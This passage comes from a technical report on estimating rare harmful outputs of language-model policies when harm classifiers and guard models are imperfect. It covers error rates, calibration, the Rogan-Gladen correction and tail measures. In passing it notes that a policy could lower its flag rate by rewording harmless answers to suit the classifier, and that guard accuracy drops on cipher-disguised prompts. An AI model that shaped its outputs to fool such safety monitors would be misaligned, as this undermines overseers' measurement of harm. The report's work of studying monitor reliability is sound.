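which is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5 in the example. A response that scores 4 points higher is only 2 points more harmful on average, because part of a high score is luck. With best-guess error the slope is 1, since the average severity at each score equals the score. Noise also spreads the scores out more than true harm, and best guesses spread them less, which is why noise tends to raise the apparent tail and best guesses to lower it.

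Real scores may contain both kinds of error, and a slope fitted to all responses can be wrong for the worst 1%. A developer can label extra high-scoring responses to check the tail. This distorts the slope of score on severity unless the calculation weights the responses to undo the selection, but it does not bias the slope of severity on score if that relation is a straight line.

The fourth form, differential error, occurs when the errors depend on some other feature Z, such as topic, language, style or the policy that wrote the response:

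P(S | H, Z) ≠ P(S | H)

The sensitivity of 0.8 above could be an average of 1.0 for 50 bluntly worded harmful responses and 0.6 for 50 polite ones. If training makes the policy more polite, sensitivity falls towards 0.6 even though the classifier hasn't changed. One can check for this by comparing scores or flags across groups among responses with the same true harm. For graded scores, one can regress the score on a trusted measure of severity and the group. A nonzero coefficient for the group indicates differential error.

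Comparing responses with the same score is a separate test, and a classifier can pass it while failing the first test. Suppose the classifier recognizes only the topic, and in the bottom row the two responses scored 2 are about cooking and the two scored 6 are about chemistry. The average severity in each topic equals the score, so the classifier passes this test. It fails the first because each topic includes a response of severity 4, but the cooking one scores 2 and the chemistry one scores 6.

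### Scores without a unit of severity

The slope alone can be used to distinguish noisy scores from best guesses only if the score and the trusted severity share a scale. Halving the noisy scores in the top row and adding 2 gives 2, 4, 4 and 6. The ranking is the same, but the slope of severity on score is now 1, so the noisy scores have become best guesses.

A Bradley-Terry cost model, which is one fitted to pairwise comparisons as in Safe RLHF, has no natural unit of severity. If a share p of annotators ranks response a as more harmful than response b, the best-fitting difference between their scores is

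C(a) − C(b) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The gap between two responses' harm scores is the log-odds that annotators rank one as more harmful than the other, which is about 1.0 when 73% of them agree and 2.2 when 90% do. The gap measures how consistently people rank the two responses, so a gap of 2.2 may mean that one is slightly ruder than the other or that it could get someone killed. If everyone agrees, the formula sets no finite gap, and its size depends on how long training lasts and how strongly training discourages large scores. The BeaverTails rule that safe responses always rank above unsafe ones creates many pairs with this kind of complete agreement.

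The margin κ of 10 in the RAD experiments is hard to interpret for this reason. Between two responses to the same prompt, a gap of 10 would mean that about 22,000 comparisons favor one response for each one that favors the other, a ratio far too high for any set of human rankings to establish. Dai and colleagues treat the zero point in Safe RLHF as the score of an imaginary response on the border between safe and unsafe, but this does not make the size of the gap easier to interpret.

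Quantiles cope with this better than CVaR. If g is a continuous, increasing function, then

quantile of g(S) = g(quantile of S)

and no such rule holds for averages, including CVaR. Take two policies with twenty responses each, of which eighteen score 0. The first policy's two worst responses both score 4, and the second policy's score 1 and 6. The CVaR of the worst 10% is 4 for the first policy and 3.5 for the second, so the second looks safer. Squaring every score preserves the rankings, but the CVaRs become 16 and 18.5, and now the first looks safer. The quantile at level 0.95 is 4 for the first policy and 1 for the second before squaring, and 16 and 1 after it, so the order stays the same.

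If more harmful responses always scored higher, a developer could find the severity that a quantile limit corresponds to by having trusted labellers rate responses that score close to the limit. For a CVaR limit, the developer would need to know how severity changes with score everywhere above that point.

Such rescalings can be large in practice. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured how overconfident six general-purpose language models were as content moderators, and corrected each one by dividing its log-odds by a constant, the temperature. The best temperature ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At 9.0, a stated probability of 99.99% becomes 74%. The correction left every ranking and flag unchanged, but it would greatly change a CVaR computed from the probabilities.

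### Measured error rates

Safe RLHF's cost models ranked pairs of test responses in the same order as the crowdworkers 74.47%, 76.07% and 74.17% of the time in the three training rounds. These accuracies are close to the 73% ceiling estimated from BeaverTails, which suggests that much of the remaining error was disagreement among the annotators. The ceiling comes from different data than the accuracies, though, and Safe RLHF reports that its own crowdworkers agreed on safety 66.53% of the time, somewhat more often than the BeaverTails annotators.

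Accuracy on the safe-or-unsafe label was 95.62% in the first round and about 85% in later rounds, when the data included prompts that researchers had written to expose the model's weaknesses. The first-round figure is above the 90% ceiling, so those test labels were presumably more consistent than the ones in the larger dataset.

Three evaluations from 2026 give separate rates for false alarms and missed harm. Ovalle and colleagues tested classifiers on 4,338 responses. *TRACE*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, compared 18 guard models on 5,000 sets of prompts, reasoning traces and final responses. Guard models are classifiers built to screen prompts and outputs. Hu drew about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, and half of the items were harmful.

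| Evaluation | Classifier | False alarms (share of safe items) | Missed harm (share of harmful items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovalle and colleagues, responses | Iris Content Guard | 5.8% | 5% |
| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12.8% | 6% |
| | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 8.6% | 39% |
| Wu and colleagues, final responses | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 14.8% | 10.6% |
| Hu, mixed items | Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| | gpt-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
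| | OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |

The missed-harm figures for Ovalle and colleagues are again calculated from their accuracy scores. Their classifier has the lowest error rates in the table, but they also designed the policy and the benchmark, and panels of language models labelled both the training data and the test responses. Some of its lead may therefore come from training on that policy, which the two other models in that test read in a prompt. Wu and colleagues also used the majority vote of three language models as the correct label. None of these rates measures error against careful human labelling.

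The lowest false-alarm rate in the table, 5.8%, is almost six times the size of a 1% tail. Ovalle and colleagues also tested each classifier with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe responses. Iris Content Guard then caught 93.2% of harmful responses, and the next best classifier caught 65.7%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 31.0%, down from about 94% at its usual threshold. Scores from reasoning models like this one cluster near 0 and 1, so a stricter threshold discards many true violations along with the false alarms. A tail limit would have the same problem, because it depends on differences among the highest scores.

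Error rates also vary by topic. At the 5% limit, Iris Content Guard caught 88.3% of harmful requests about grooming and coercive control but 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. For harmful responses, it caught from 86.2% for violence to 100% for fraud, though these topics had only 58 and 75 harmful examples, respectively. Classifiers do especially badly on harms their policy leaves out. ShieldGemma, a Google classifier that covers four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in Hu's comparison.

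Differences between languages are harder to establish. Wu and colleagues report that 17 of the 18 guard models had higher F1 scores on Chinese final responses than on English ones. But F1, which combines missed harm and false alarms, also depends on how common harm is in the test data. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity has an F1 of 90% when half the items are harmful and 78% when a fifth are. Some of the gap could therefore appear even if a model had the same sensitivity and specificity in both languages. The same caution applies to the drop in YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 on final responses, from 86% to 35%, when prompts were disguised with ciphers.

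Wording also affects errors. In Hu's examples, Llama-3.1-8B flagged a person's account of coming out to their parents, and OLMo-2-7B passed a statement without slurs that said disabled children should be kept out of public schools. The letters assigned to the answers can also matter. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the model's main type of error reversed in four of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

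A harm classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the responses it gives a 30% probability of harm are harmful. Calibration is usually summarized by expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. This error ranged from 0.126 to 0.368 for Hu's six general-purpose models and averaged 0.13 for four guard models on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data. A classifier with low calibration error can still be unsafe to rely on. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest errors, 0.127, but missed more than half of the harmful items. Conversely, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guard models it tested but had less reliable confidence.

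Calibration on a benchmark also does not carry over to a policy that is rarely harmful. Suppose 90% of the items that score 0.9 are harmful on a test set that is half harmful, as Hu's is. That score is then nine times as common among harmful items as among harmless ones. If only 1% of a policy's responses are harmful, the odds that a response with this score is harmful are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

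Accuracy can also drop when content differs from the training data. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a safety classifier scored 0.834 on validation data that resembled its training data and 0.448 on test data that did not. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that all ten guard models tested were less accurate on newly written prompts than on public ones, although there were only 145 new prompts.

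Such a failure may not show up in the classifier's confidence. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a toxicity classifier that reads a language model's internal representations of text. To simulate an update to the model, they added random noise to the representations. The classifier's ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones fell to the level of chance, but its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its mistakes had a confidence above 0.8. They describe the noise as rotating the representations by about one degree, but by their formula it has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of roughly 900 dimensions. That amounts to about 0.6 of a representation's length, or a rotation of about 30 degrees. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how often real updates break a classifier, but it shows that average confidence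 can stay fairly high after one has broken.

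## False alarms and misses in yes-or-no harm flags

Many harm classifiers output a yes-or-no flag, and the simplest tail limit on flags is a maximum rate, such as 1% of responses. Two groups of responses contribute to that rate. If a share θ of responses is truly harmful, a classifier with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp flags a fraction Se of them and a fraction 1 − Sp of the rest. The share of all responses that it flags, called the apparent rate p, is therefore

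p = θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp)

Suppose a policy generates 100,000 responses, 500 of them harmful, and the limit on the harmful share is 1%. The true rate is 0.5%, so the policy satisfies the limit. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
| All | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

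The apparent rate is 2.44%, almost five times the true rate, so the policy exceeds the limit. Only 450 of the 2,440 flags, or 18%, are correct. A policy that never wrote anything harmful would still get 2,000 flags, a rate of 2%, so reducing harm alone cannot satisfy the limit. The multiplier would keep rising, and the policy could lower the flag rate enough only by changing its harmless responses so that the classifier flagged fewer of them.

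### The break-even rate

The apparent rate equals the true rate when false alarms and misses are equally numerous, that is, when (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) = θ(1 − Se). Solving for θ gives the break-even rate:

θ = (1 − Sp) / ((1 − Sp) + (1 − Se))

Flags overstate harm when the true harm rate is below the break-even rate, and understate it when the true rate is above. For this classifier, the break-even rate is 0.02/0.12, or about 17%. The error rates in the previous section's table imply break-even rates between 15% and 92%, and Qwen3Guard's usual threshold gives about 3%. All of these classifiers would therefore overstate the harm of a policy that is harmful 1% of the time.

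A classifier with a very strict threshold can instead make a policy that exceeds the 1% limit appear to meet it. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.998, and the policy's true rate is 1.3%. In 100,000 responses, the classifier flags 780 of the 1,300 harmful ones and adds about 197 false alarms, so the apparent rate is 0.98%. The break-even rate here is only 0.5%, and the classifier understates any true rate above it.

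A measured rate can be close to the true rate even when individual flags are wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model that judged whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. These 24 errors shifted the measured rate by only 4 percentage points, because the false positives offset 8 of the false negatives.

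Flag rates also understate progress. Rearranging the formula gives p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ, where J is the Youden index, so each percentage-point drop in true harm lowers the apparent rate by only J points. If training cuts true harm by 90%, from 5% to 0.5%, the first classifier's flag rate falls by only 62%, from 6.4% to 2.44%.

### The quantile and CVaR of a flag

A flag is either 0 or 1, so its quantile must also be 0 or 1. The 0.99 quantile is 0 if the flag rate is at most 1% and 1 if the rate is higher, so flag rates of 1.01% and 60% have the same quantile. In both examples above, the flags give the wrong quantile. It is 1 instead of 0 for the first policy and 0 instead of 1 for the second.

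The CVaR of a flag is the flagged share of the worst 1 − τ of responses:

CVaR = min( p / (1 − τ), 1 )

At τ = 0.99, the first policy's CVaR is 0.5 for true harm and 1 for flags. The second policy's is 1 for true harm and 0.98 for flags. CVaR rises gradually with the flag rate up to 1%, then stays at 1. A harmless policy with 2% false alarms therefore has the same CVaR as a policy that writes only harmful responses, and a training method that limits this CVaR cannot distinguish them.

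Small batches add to the problem. In a batch of 64 responses, one flag already makes the flag rate 1.6%. A harmless policy would get at least one false alarm in 73% of such batches (1 − 0.98⁶⁴), and the quantile would be 1 in each of them.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the developer knows the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, the apparent-rate formula can be solved for the true rate:

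θ = (p + Sp − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The numerator subtracts the flags a harmless policy would receive, and dividing by J scales up the remainder to account for misses. In the main example, 2.44% minus 2% leaves 0.44%, and dividing by 0.88 gives 0.5%, the true rate. In the reverse example, 0.977% minus 0.2% leaves 0.777%, and dividing by 0.598 gives 1.3%.

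The correction can use trusted labels from a sample with far more harm than the policy produces, because sensitivity is measured only on harmful responses and specificity only on harmless ones. The shares of flagged and unflagged responses that are harmful do not transfer from that sample to the policy, for the same reason that calibration does not. In a labelled sample that is half harmful, 97.8% of the responses that the first classifier flags are harmful, as are 9.3% of those it does not flag. Applying these shares to the policy's 2,440 flagged and 97,560 unflagged responses would give an estimate of about 11,400 harmful responses, when the true number is 500.

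In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation for language-model judges, which grade other models' responses. They kept the true rate at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. The Rogan-Gladen estimate remained unbiased, while three other ways of using the labels became biased whenever the two rates differed. This result depends on sensitivity and specificity being the same in both sets, and training can make them differ.

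### When the error rates are too high

The correction breaks down when J is zero, because the classifier then flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. Economists study the same problem in regressions that predict a yes-or-no outcome from survey data. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, considered what happens when some recorded answers are wrong. With α₀ for the chance that a true "no" appears as "yes", α₁ for the chance that a true "yes" appears as "no", and F for the true probability of "yes" given a person's characteristics, the model is

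P(recorded "yes") = α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁)·F

This is the apparent-rate formula again, with α₀ = 1 − Sp and α₁ = 1 − Se. The method requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1, or equivalently J to be positive. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls this condition relatively weak because it excludes only cases where there is so much error that one cannot tell, on average, which outcome occurred.

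Without the condition, two opposite explanations fit the data equally well. The apparent rate of 2.44% could come from a policy that is harmful 0.5% of the time and a classifier that flags 2% of harmless responses and misses 10% of harmful ones. It could also come from a policy that is harmful 99.5% of the time and a classifier that flags 90% of harmless responses and misses 98% of harmful ones.

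A classifier can meet the condition and still not be useful. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B's two error rates sum to 0.925, so J is 0.075, and the correction would multiply any error in the flag rate by about 13.

The econometric method can estimate both error rates without trusted labels by examining how recorded outcomes vary with people's characteristics. For example, among people who almost certainly did not change jobs, most recorded job changes must be mistakes. A developer could similarly look at flags on responses to plainly innocent prompts. In US survey data, Hausman and colleagues estimated that 6% of people who had kept their jobs were recorded as having changed them, and 31% of those who had changed jobs were recorded as having stayed. A second method, with weaker assumptions about the form of the relationship between characteristics and job changes, put these rates at 4% and 40%.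 This gap may be tolerable in labour economics, but a 2-point uncertainty in the false-alarm rate is twice the size of a 1% limit.

The basic model also assumes that errors are unrelated to the characteristics in the regression. Meyer and Mittag (2017), in *Misclassification in binary choice models*, dropped this assumption and found that estimated effects were still too small in most situations. Wrongly assuming no relation made the bias worse for every estimator they examined. For harm flags, the same mistake would be using a single specificity for cooking and medical questions when the classifier raises many more false alarms on the medical ones. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, recommend separate sensitivities and specificities where errors vary between groups.

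### How many labels the correction needs

Developers rarely know sensitivity and specificity and have to estimate them from trusted labels. With n responses scored by the classifier, m₁ trusted labels on harmful responses and m₀ on harmless ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / J²

The three terms contribute very unequally in the main example:

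| Estimated quantity | Sample | Contribution to the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 100,000 responses | 0.06 points |
| Sensitivity | 100 harmful responses | 0.02 points |
| Specificity | 1,000 harmless responses | 0.50 points |

A small error in specificity matters more than an equal error in sensitivity because it applies to the 99,500 harmless responses rather than the 500 harmful ones. The standard error from estimating specificity is as large as the 0.5% harm rate the developer wants to measure. Reducing it to 0.1 percentage points would take about 25,000 labeled harmless responses.

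Medical studies face the same difficulty. Edwards and colleagues applied the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

In the main example, trusted labels would be more useful without the classifier. If labellers read 1,000 randomly chosen responses from the policy and counted the harmful ones, the standard error of the estimated harm rate would be 0.22 points, less than half that of the correction. With 25,000 responses, it would be 0.04 points.

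Lee and colleagues worked out when each approach is more precise. If the classifier can score unlimited responses and the labelled sample is large, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has the lower variance when

θ(1 − θ) > [ (1 − θ)·Sp(1 − Sp) + θ·Se(1 − Se) ] / J²

For the classifier in the main example, this holds for true rates between about 2.9% and 88%, a range that excludes a policy near a 1% limit. Lee and colleagues also tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

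Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the labels to estimate GPT-4.1-mini's error rates and the rest to check the result. For six models, the correction moved the bias in the estimated win rates towards zero, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals of that width may be adequate for ranking chatbots with win rates near 50%, but they are too wide to check a 1% limit.

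### Alternatives to Rogan-Gladen

The correction is imprecise partly because it uses the labels only to estimate the classifier's error rates. If the labels come from a random sample of the policy's own responses, the share of harmful responses among them is also evidence about θ. Maximum likelihood uses this evidence too, by choosing the values of θ, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed counts most probable.

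Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples no standard estimator is more precise than maximum likelihood in this setting, and that Rogan-Gladen is less precise than every other correction they compared, including prediction-powered inference. They also tested the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using about 40 to 50 human labels per pair. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100, while the maximum-likelihood intervals were 27 to 30. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and dividing by J widens the intervals most when J is low.

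With rare harm, even maximum likelihood gains little from the flags. For 1,000 random labels in the main example, its standard error is about 0.20 points, compared with 0.22 for the labels alone and 0.50 for Rogan-Gladen. The flags add so little because most of them are false alarms and a tenth of the harmful responses have none. (These figures are large-sample approximations, and such a sample would contain only about five harmful responses.)

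Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restricted each error rate in maximum likelihood estimation to a 75% credible interval calculated from the labels. This can introduce some bias but reduces the variance. Across synthetic and real evaluation tasks, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of competing methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately.

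Such limits would still leave the harm rate in the main example uncertain. If labellers found 20 false alarms among 1,000 harmless responses, the 75% interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 1.6% to 2.6%. A rate of 1.6% implies that almost 1% of the policy's responses are harmful. At 2.6%, false alarms alone would exceed the observed flags. The harm rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to roughly the constraint's limit.

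A developer who only needs to know whether the policy meets the limit can use a statistical test instead of an estimate. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for imperfect judges that controls the chance of approving a model whose failure rate is too high. The test converts the limit into a flag rate and adds a safety margin for uncertainty about the judge's errors. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and Safe RLHF data, the test was much less likely to approve a safe model when the judge's error rates had to be estimated than when they were known.

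The same loss occurs in the main example. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is 0.5% plus 1.645 standard errors, or about 1.3%, so the policy would fail this test even though its true rate is half the limit. *Noisy but Valid* includes one comparison with a failure limit of 25% and 100 human labels, a much easier setting than a 1% tail.

### Estimates below zero

The corrected rate is negative whenever the apparent rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. In the main example, 1,000 harmless labels would contain 20 false alarms on average. If they contained 25, the estimated specificity would be 0.975 and the corrected rate −0.07%. If they contained 15, the corrected rate would be 1.06%, above the limit. There is about a 15% chance of 25 or more false alarms, and about the same chance of 15 or fewer.

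Smaller samples produce worse results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity for one catalogue from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

A common remedy is to replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody tests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does the same when it uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review items are similar, so any apparent rate below 3.2% becomes an estimate of zero. It computes confidence intervals by repeating the whole calculation 10,000 times with resampled papers and newly drawn error rates, so the intervals include uncertainty about how often the judge errs.

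Replacing negative values with zero makes the average estimate too high, because it removes errors in only one direction. For a harmless policy in the main example, the average estimate would be about 0.2%. A single estimate of zero can also hide real harm. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language-model judge flagged nothing in one batch of conversations with transaction agents, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the correction can return only zero or a negative number.

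A negative estimate still carries some information. If the classifier is better than chance, its false-alarm rate cannot exceed its overall flag rate, so an apparent rate of 2.44% means that specificity on this policy's responses is at least 0.9756, ignoring sampling error in the flag rate. Edwards and colleagues suggest excluding impossible combinations of sensitivity and specificity when exploring a range of plausible values. At a sensitivity of 0.90, specificity can range from 0.9756 to 1, and the true rate from 0 to 2.7%.

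Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, make this exclusion part of the estimate. They treat the true rate and both error rates as unknown numbers between 0 and 1, and calculate how probable each combination is given the data. They applied the method to a survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,330 people tested positive. The original analysis, which adjusted for demographic differences, gave a prevalence of 2.5% to 4.2%. The specificity data were 401 samples known to be negative, two of which tested positive. Gelman and Carpenter's 95% interval was 0 to 1.8%, so even a prevalence near zero was consistent with the test data.

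They then used a later version of the data, with 13 studies of specificity and three of sensitivity, and allowed the error rates to differ between studies. With weak assumptions about the size of those differences, the upper end of the interval rose to 16%. With only three studies of sensitivity, they could not rule out that the test missed most infections. Stronger assumptions narrowed the interval to between 0.1% and 2.1%. A developer who takes a harm classifier's error rates from a few benchmarks would have to make a similar assumption about how much those rates vary.

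### Comparing two policies

The Rogan-Gladen correction can reduce the number of labels needed if a developer estimates the classifier's error rates once and reuses them across models. This works only if the classifier makes errors at the same rates on every model's responses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption with two language models answering questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers.

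On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a Youden's J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Its uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then stretched from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

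The method also failed on mathematics, where the judge was better and the two models were almost equally accurate. Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead, but it was 4.6 points behind according to Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts and 8.9 points behind after the shared correction. The difference between the judge's J values for the two models could have been sampling error, so a check for unequal error rates would not have clearly ruled out using the same rates for both. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its uncertainty, and weakening the conclusion if J is low or the difference is large.

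Comparisons between policies are even less reliable when harm is rare. Suppose a later version of the policy in the main example has a true harm rate of 0.9%, but its harmless answers are worded differently, and the classifier's specificity on them is 0.985. Its apparent rate is 2.30%. Correcting this with the old specificity of 0.98 gives an estimate of 0.34%, so the new version looks safer than the old one, whose rate is 0.5%, although its true harm rate is nearly twice as high.

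### Several severity grades

If trusted labellers and the classifier both assign one of several severity grades, the same kind of correction can recover the true share of each grade. Instead of a sensitivity and specificity, the developer estimates a misclassification matrix M, whose entry in row a and column b is the probability that a response of true grade b receives grade a. With π for the true shares and q for the shares that the classifier reports,

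q = Mπ, so π = M⁻¹q

The inverse exists if no column of M is a combination of the others. With two grades, the calculation reduces to Rogan-Gladen.

Suppose harmless responses have severity 0, moderate ones 4 and severe ones 10, and the classifier has this misclassification matrix:

| Classifier's grade | Truly harmless | Truly moderate | Truly severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.980 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
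| Moderate | 0.014 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Severe | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Of 100,000 responses, the classifier grades 96,390 as harmless, 2,572 as moderate and 1,038 as severe. The worst 1% of its grades are all severe, so the 0.99 quantile and the CVaR are both 10.

Let m and s be the true numbers of moderate and severe responses, which leaves 100,000 − m − s harmless ones. The last two rows of the matrix then give

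1,400 + 0.686m + 0.286s = 2,572

600 + 0.094m + 0.594s = 1,038

The solution is m = 1,500 and s = 500, so the worst 1,000 responses are 500 severe and 500 moderate ones. The corrected CVaR is (500 × 10 + 500 × 4)/1,000 = 7, and the corrected quantile is 4. More than half of the responses the classifier graded as severe were harmless.

The result depends heavily on the 0.006 entry, the share of harmless responses that the classifier grades as severe. If the developer estimated this share as 0.007, the corrected number of severe responses would fall from 500 to 323 and the CVaR from 7 to 5.9. At 0.009, the corrected number would be negative. An estimate based on 1,000 responses labeled harmless would be 0.009 or higher about 15% of the time.

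Lee and colleagues simulated the matrix correction with 1,000 invented papers, six grades from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and 200 labelled examples. Fifty papers belonged in each extreme grade, but the simulated judge tended to choose middle grades, so it undercounted both tails.

| Grade | True number | Judge's average | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reject | 50 | 39.8 (1.9) | 53.7 (3.8) |
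| Strong accept | 50 | 43.2 (1.1) | 57.0 (3.7) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors over ten simulation runs. The correction brought the average closer to the truth for "strong reject" but not for "strong accept", though the difference of 7 papers there is within twice its standard error. A developer would have only one run, and these standard errors imply that a single corrected count typically varies by about 12 papers. That is about as large as the uncorrected count's typical error, including both bias and variation, for "strong reject", and larger than it for "strong accept".

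More grades require more labels, because the number of independent error rates rises from six with three grades to 30 with six. The developer also has to find enough truly severe responses to estimate the rates in the severe column. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades or assuming that the judge never errs by more than a grade or two. Merging makes the estimates more stable, but if the developer in the three-grade example merged moderate and severe, they could no longer tell from the corrected shares whether the tail had a CVaR of 4 or 10.

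## Independent noise in graded harm scores

When severity has many grades or varies continuously, a misclassification matrix becomes unmanageable, and it is easier to describe each error as the difference between the score and true harm. In the simplest case, independent noise, the score S is true harm H plus an error e that is independent of H and averages zero. A classifier would behave this way if it judged severity correctly on average but also reacted to irrelevant details such as word choice.

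Such noise tends to make the tail look larger than it is. In most tails, more responses lie just below any cutoff than just above it, so noise moves more of them up across the cutoff than down. Yue, Martinez Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Value Inference with Measurement Error*, describe this effect in earthquake records, where symmetric errors cause more recorded magnitudes than true magnitudes to exceed a high threshold. If severity follows a standard normal distribution and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1% of responses have a true severity above 2.33, but 1.9% have a score above it.

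### The size of the shift

Let f(h) be the density of true harm, meaning the share of responses per unit of severity near h, and let F(h) be the share of responses with severity h or less. Suppose that the noise adds σ to half of the responses at each severity and subtracts σ from the other half. A score is then at most s if the true severity is at most s − σ in the first half, or at most s + σ in the second:

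P(S ≤ s) = ½F(s − σ) + ½F(s + σ) ≈ F(s) + (σ²/2)·f′(s)

The approximation holds when σ is small. The two first-order changes in F have opposite signs and cancel, which leaves a term that depends on f′, the slope of the density. Other noise with mean zero and variance σ² gives the same leading term.

In the tail f′ is usually negative, so too few scores lie below the true quantile q, and the apparent quantile has to be higher. Moving the cutoff up by a small distance d adds about f(q)·d to the share below it. Setting this equal to the shortfall gives

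apparent quantile ≈ q − (σ²/2)·f′(q)/f(q)

Jochmans and Weidner derived this result in *Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws* (2018) and describe it as new. Economists often credit Andrew Chesher with small-variance approximations, but his 1991 expansions were for densities and regressions, not for the quantiles of a noisy variable. In *Welfare Measurement and Measurement Error* (2002), Chesher and Schluter approximated the effect of noise on measures of inequality and poverty. They found that this effect depends on the variance of the noise and not on the form of its distribution, which is also true of the quantile formula.

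The table applies the formula at the 99th percentile, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The exact shifts assume normal noise.

| True severity | True quantile | Shift by the formula | Exact shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 2.33 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 4.61 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Pareto, with P(H > h) = 1/h² | 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Density falling in a straight line to zero at 10 | 9 | 0.125 | 0.13 |

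For the standard normal, f′/f equals −q, so the shift grows with the quantile. The scores are normal with variance 1 + 0.25, so the true 99th percentile is 2.33 and the exact 99th percentile of the scores is 2.33 × √1.25, or 2.60. For the exponential, f′/f is −1 everywhere, so the shift is σ²/2 at any high quantile. For the Pareto, f′/f is −3/q, so the shift shrinks as the quantile rises. At the 99.99th percentile, the true value is 100 and the shift is 0.004.

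Statisticians have proved more general versions of the Pareto result. According to *Shape without scale* (2026), Pere and colleagues showed in 2024 that a standard estimator of extreme quantiles in heavy-tailed data behaves the same in large samples with or without errors, provided the errors are small enough relative to the quantile. In *Moment Estimator-Based Extreme Quantile Estimation with Erroneous Observations*, Pere, Ilmonen and Viitasaari (2025) derived conditions under which errors are negligible for light tails and tails that end at a maximum value, as well as heavy tails.

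The heavy-tailed case offers little reassurance about harm scores, because a severity scale from 0 to 10 cannot have a Pareto tail. Severity has a maximum, as in the last row of the table, where the shift grows towards the top of the scale. At the 99.99th percentile of that distribution, the true severity is 9.9 but the apparent severity is 10.6, which is above the scale's maximum. The formula overestimates the apparent severity at 11.2, because the noise is no longer small compared with the distance to the maximum. If the classifier's scores also stop at 10, errors on the worst responses can only be downward, so the noise is no longer independent of true harm.

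### A rare severe cluster

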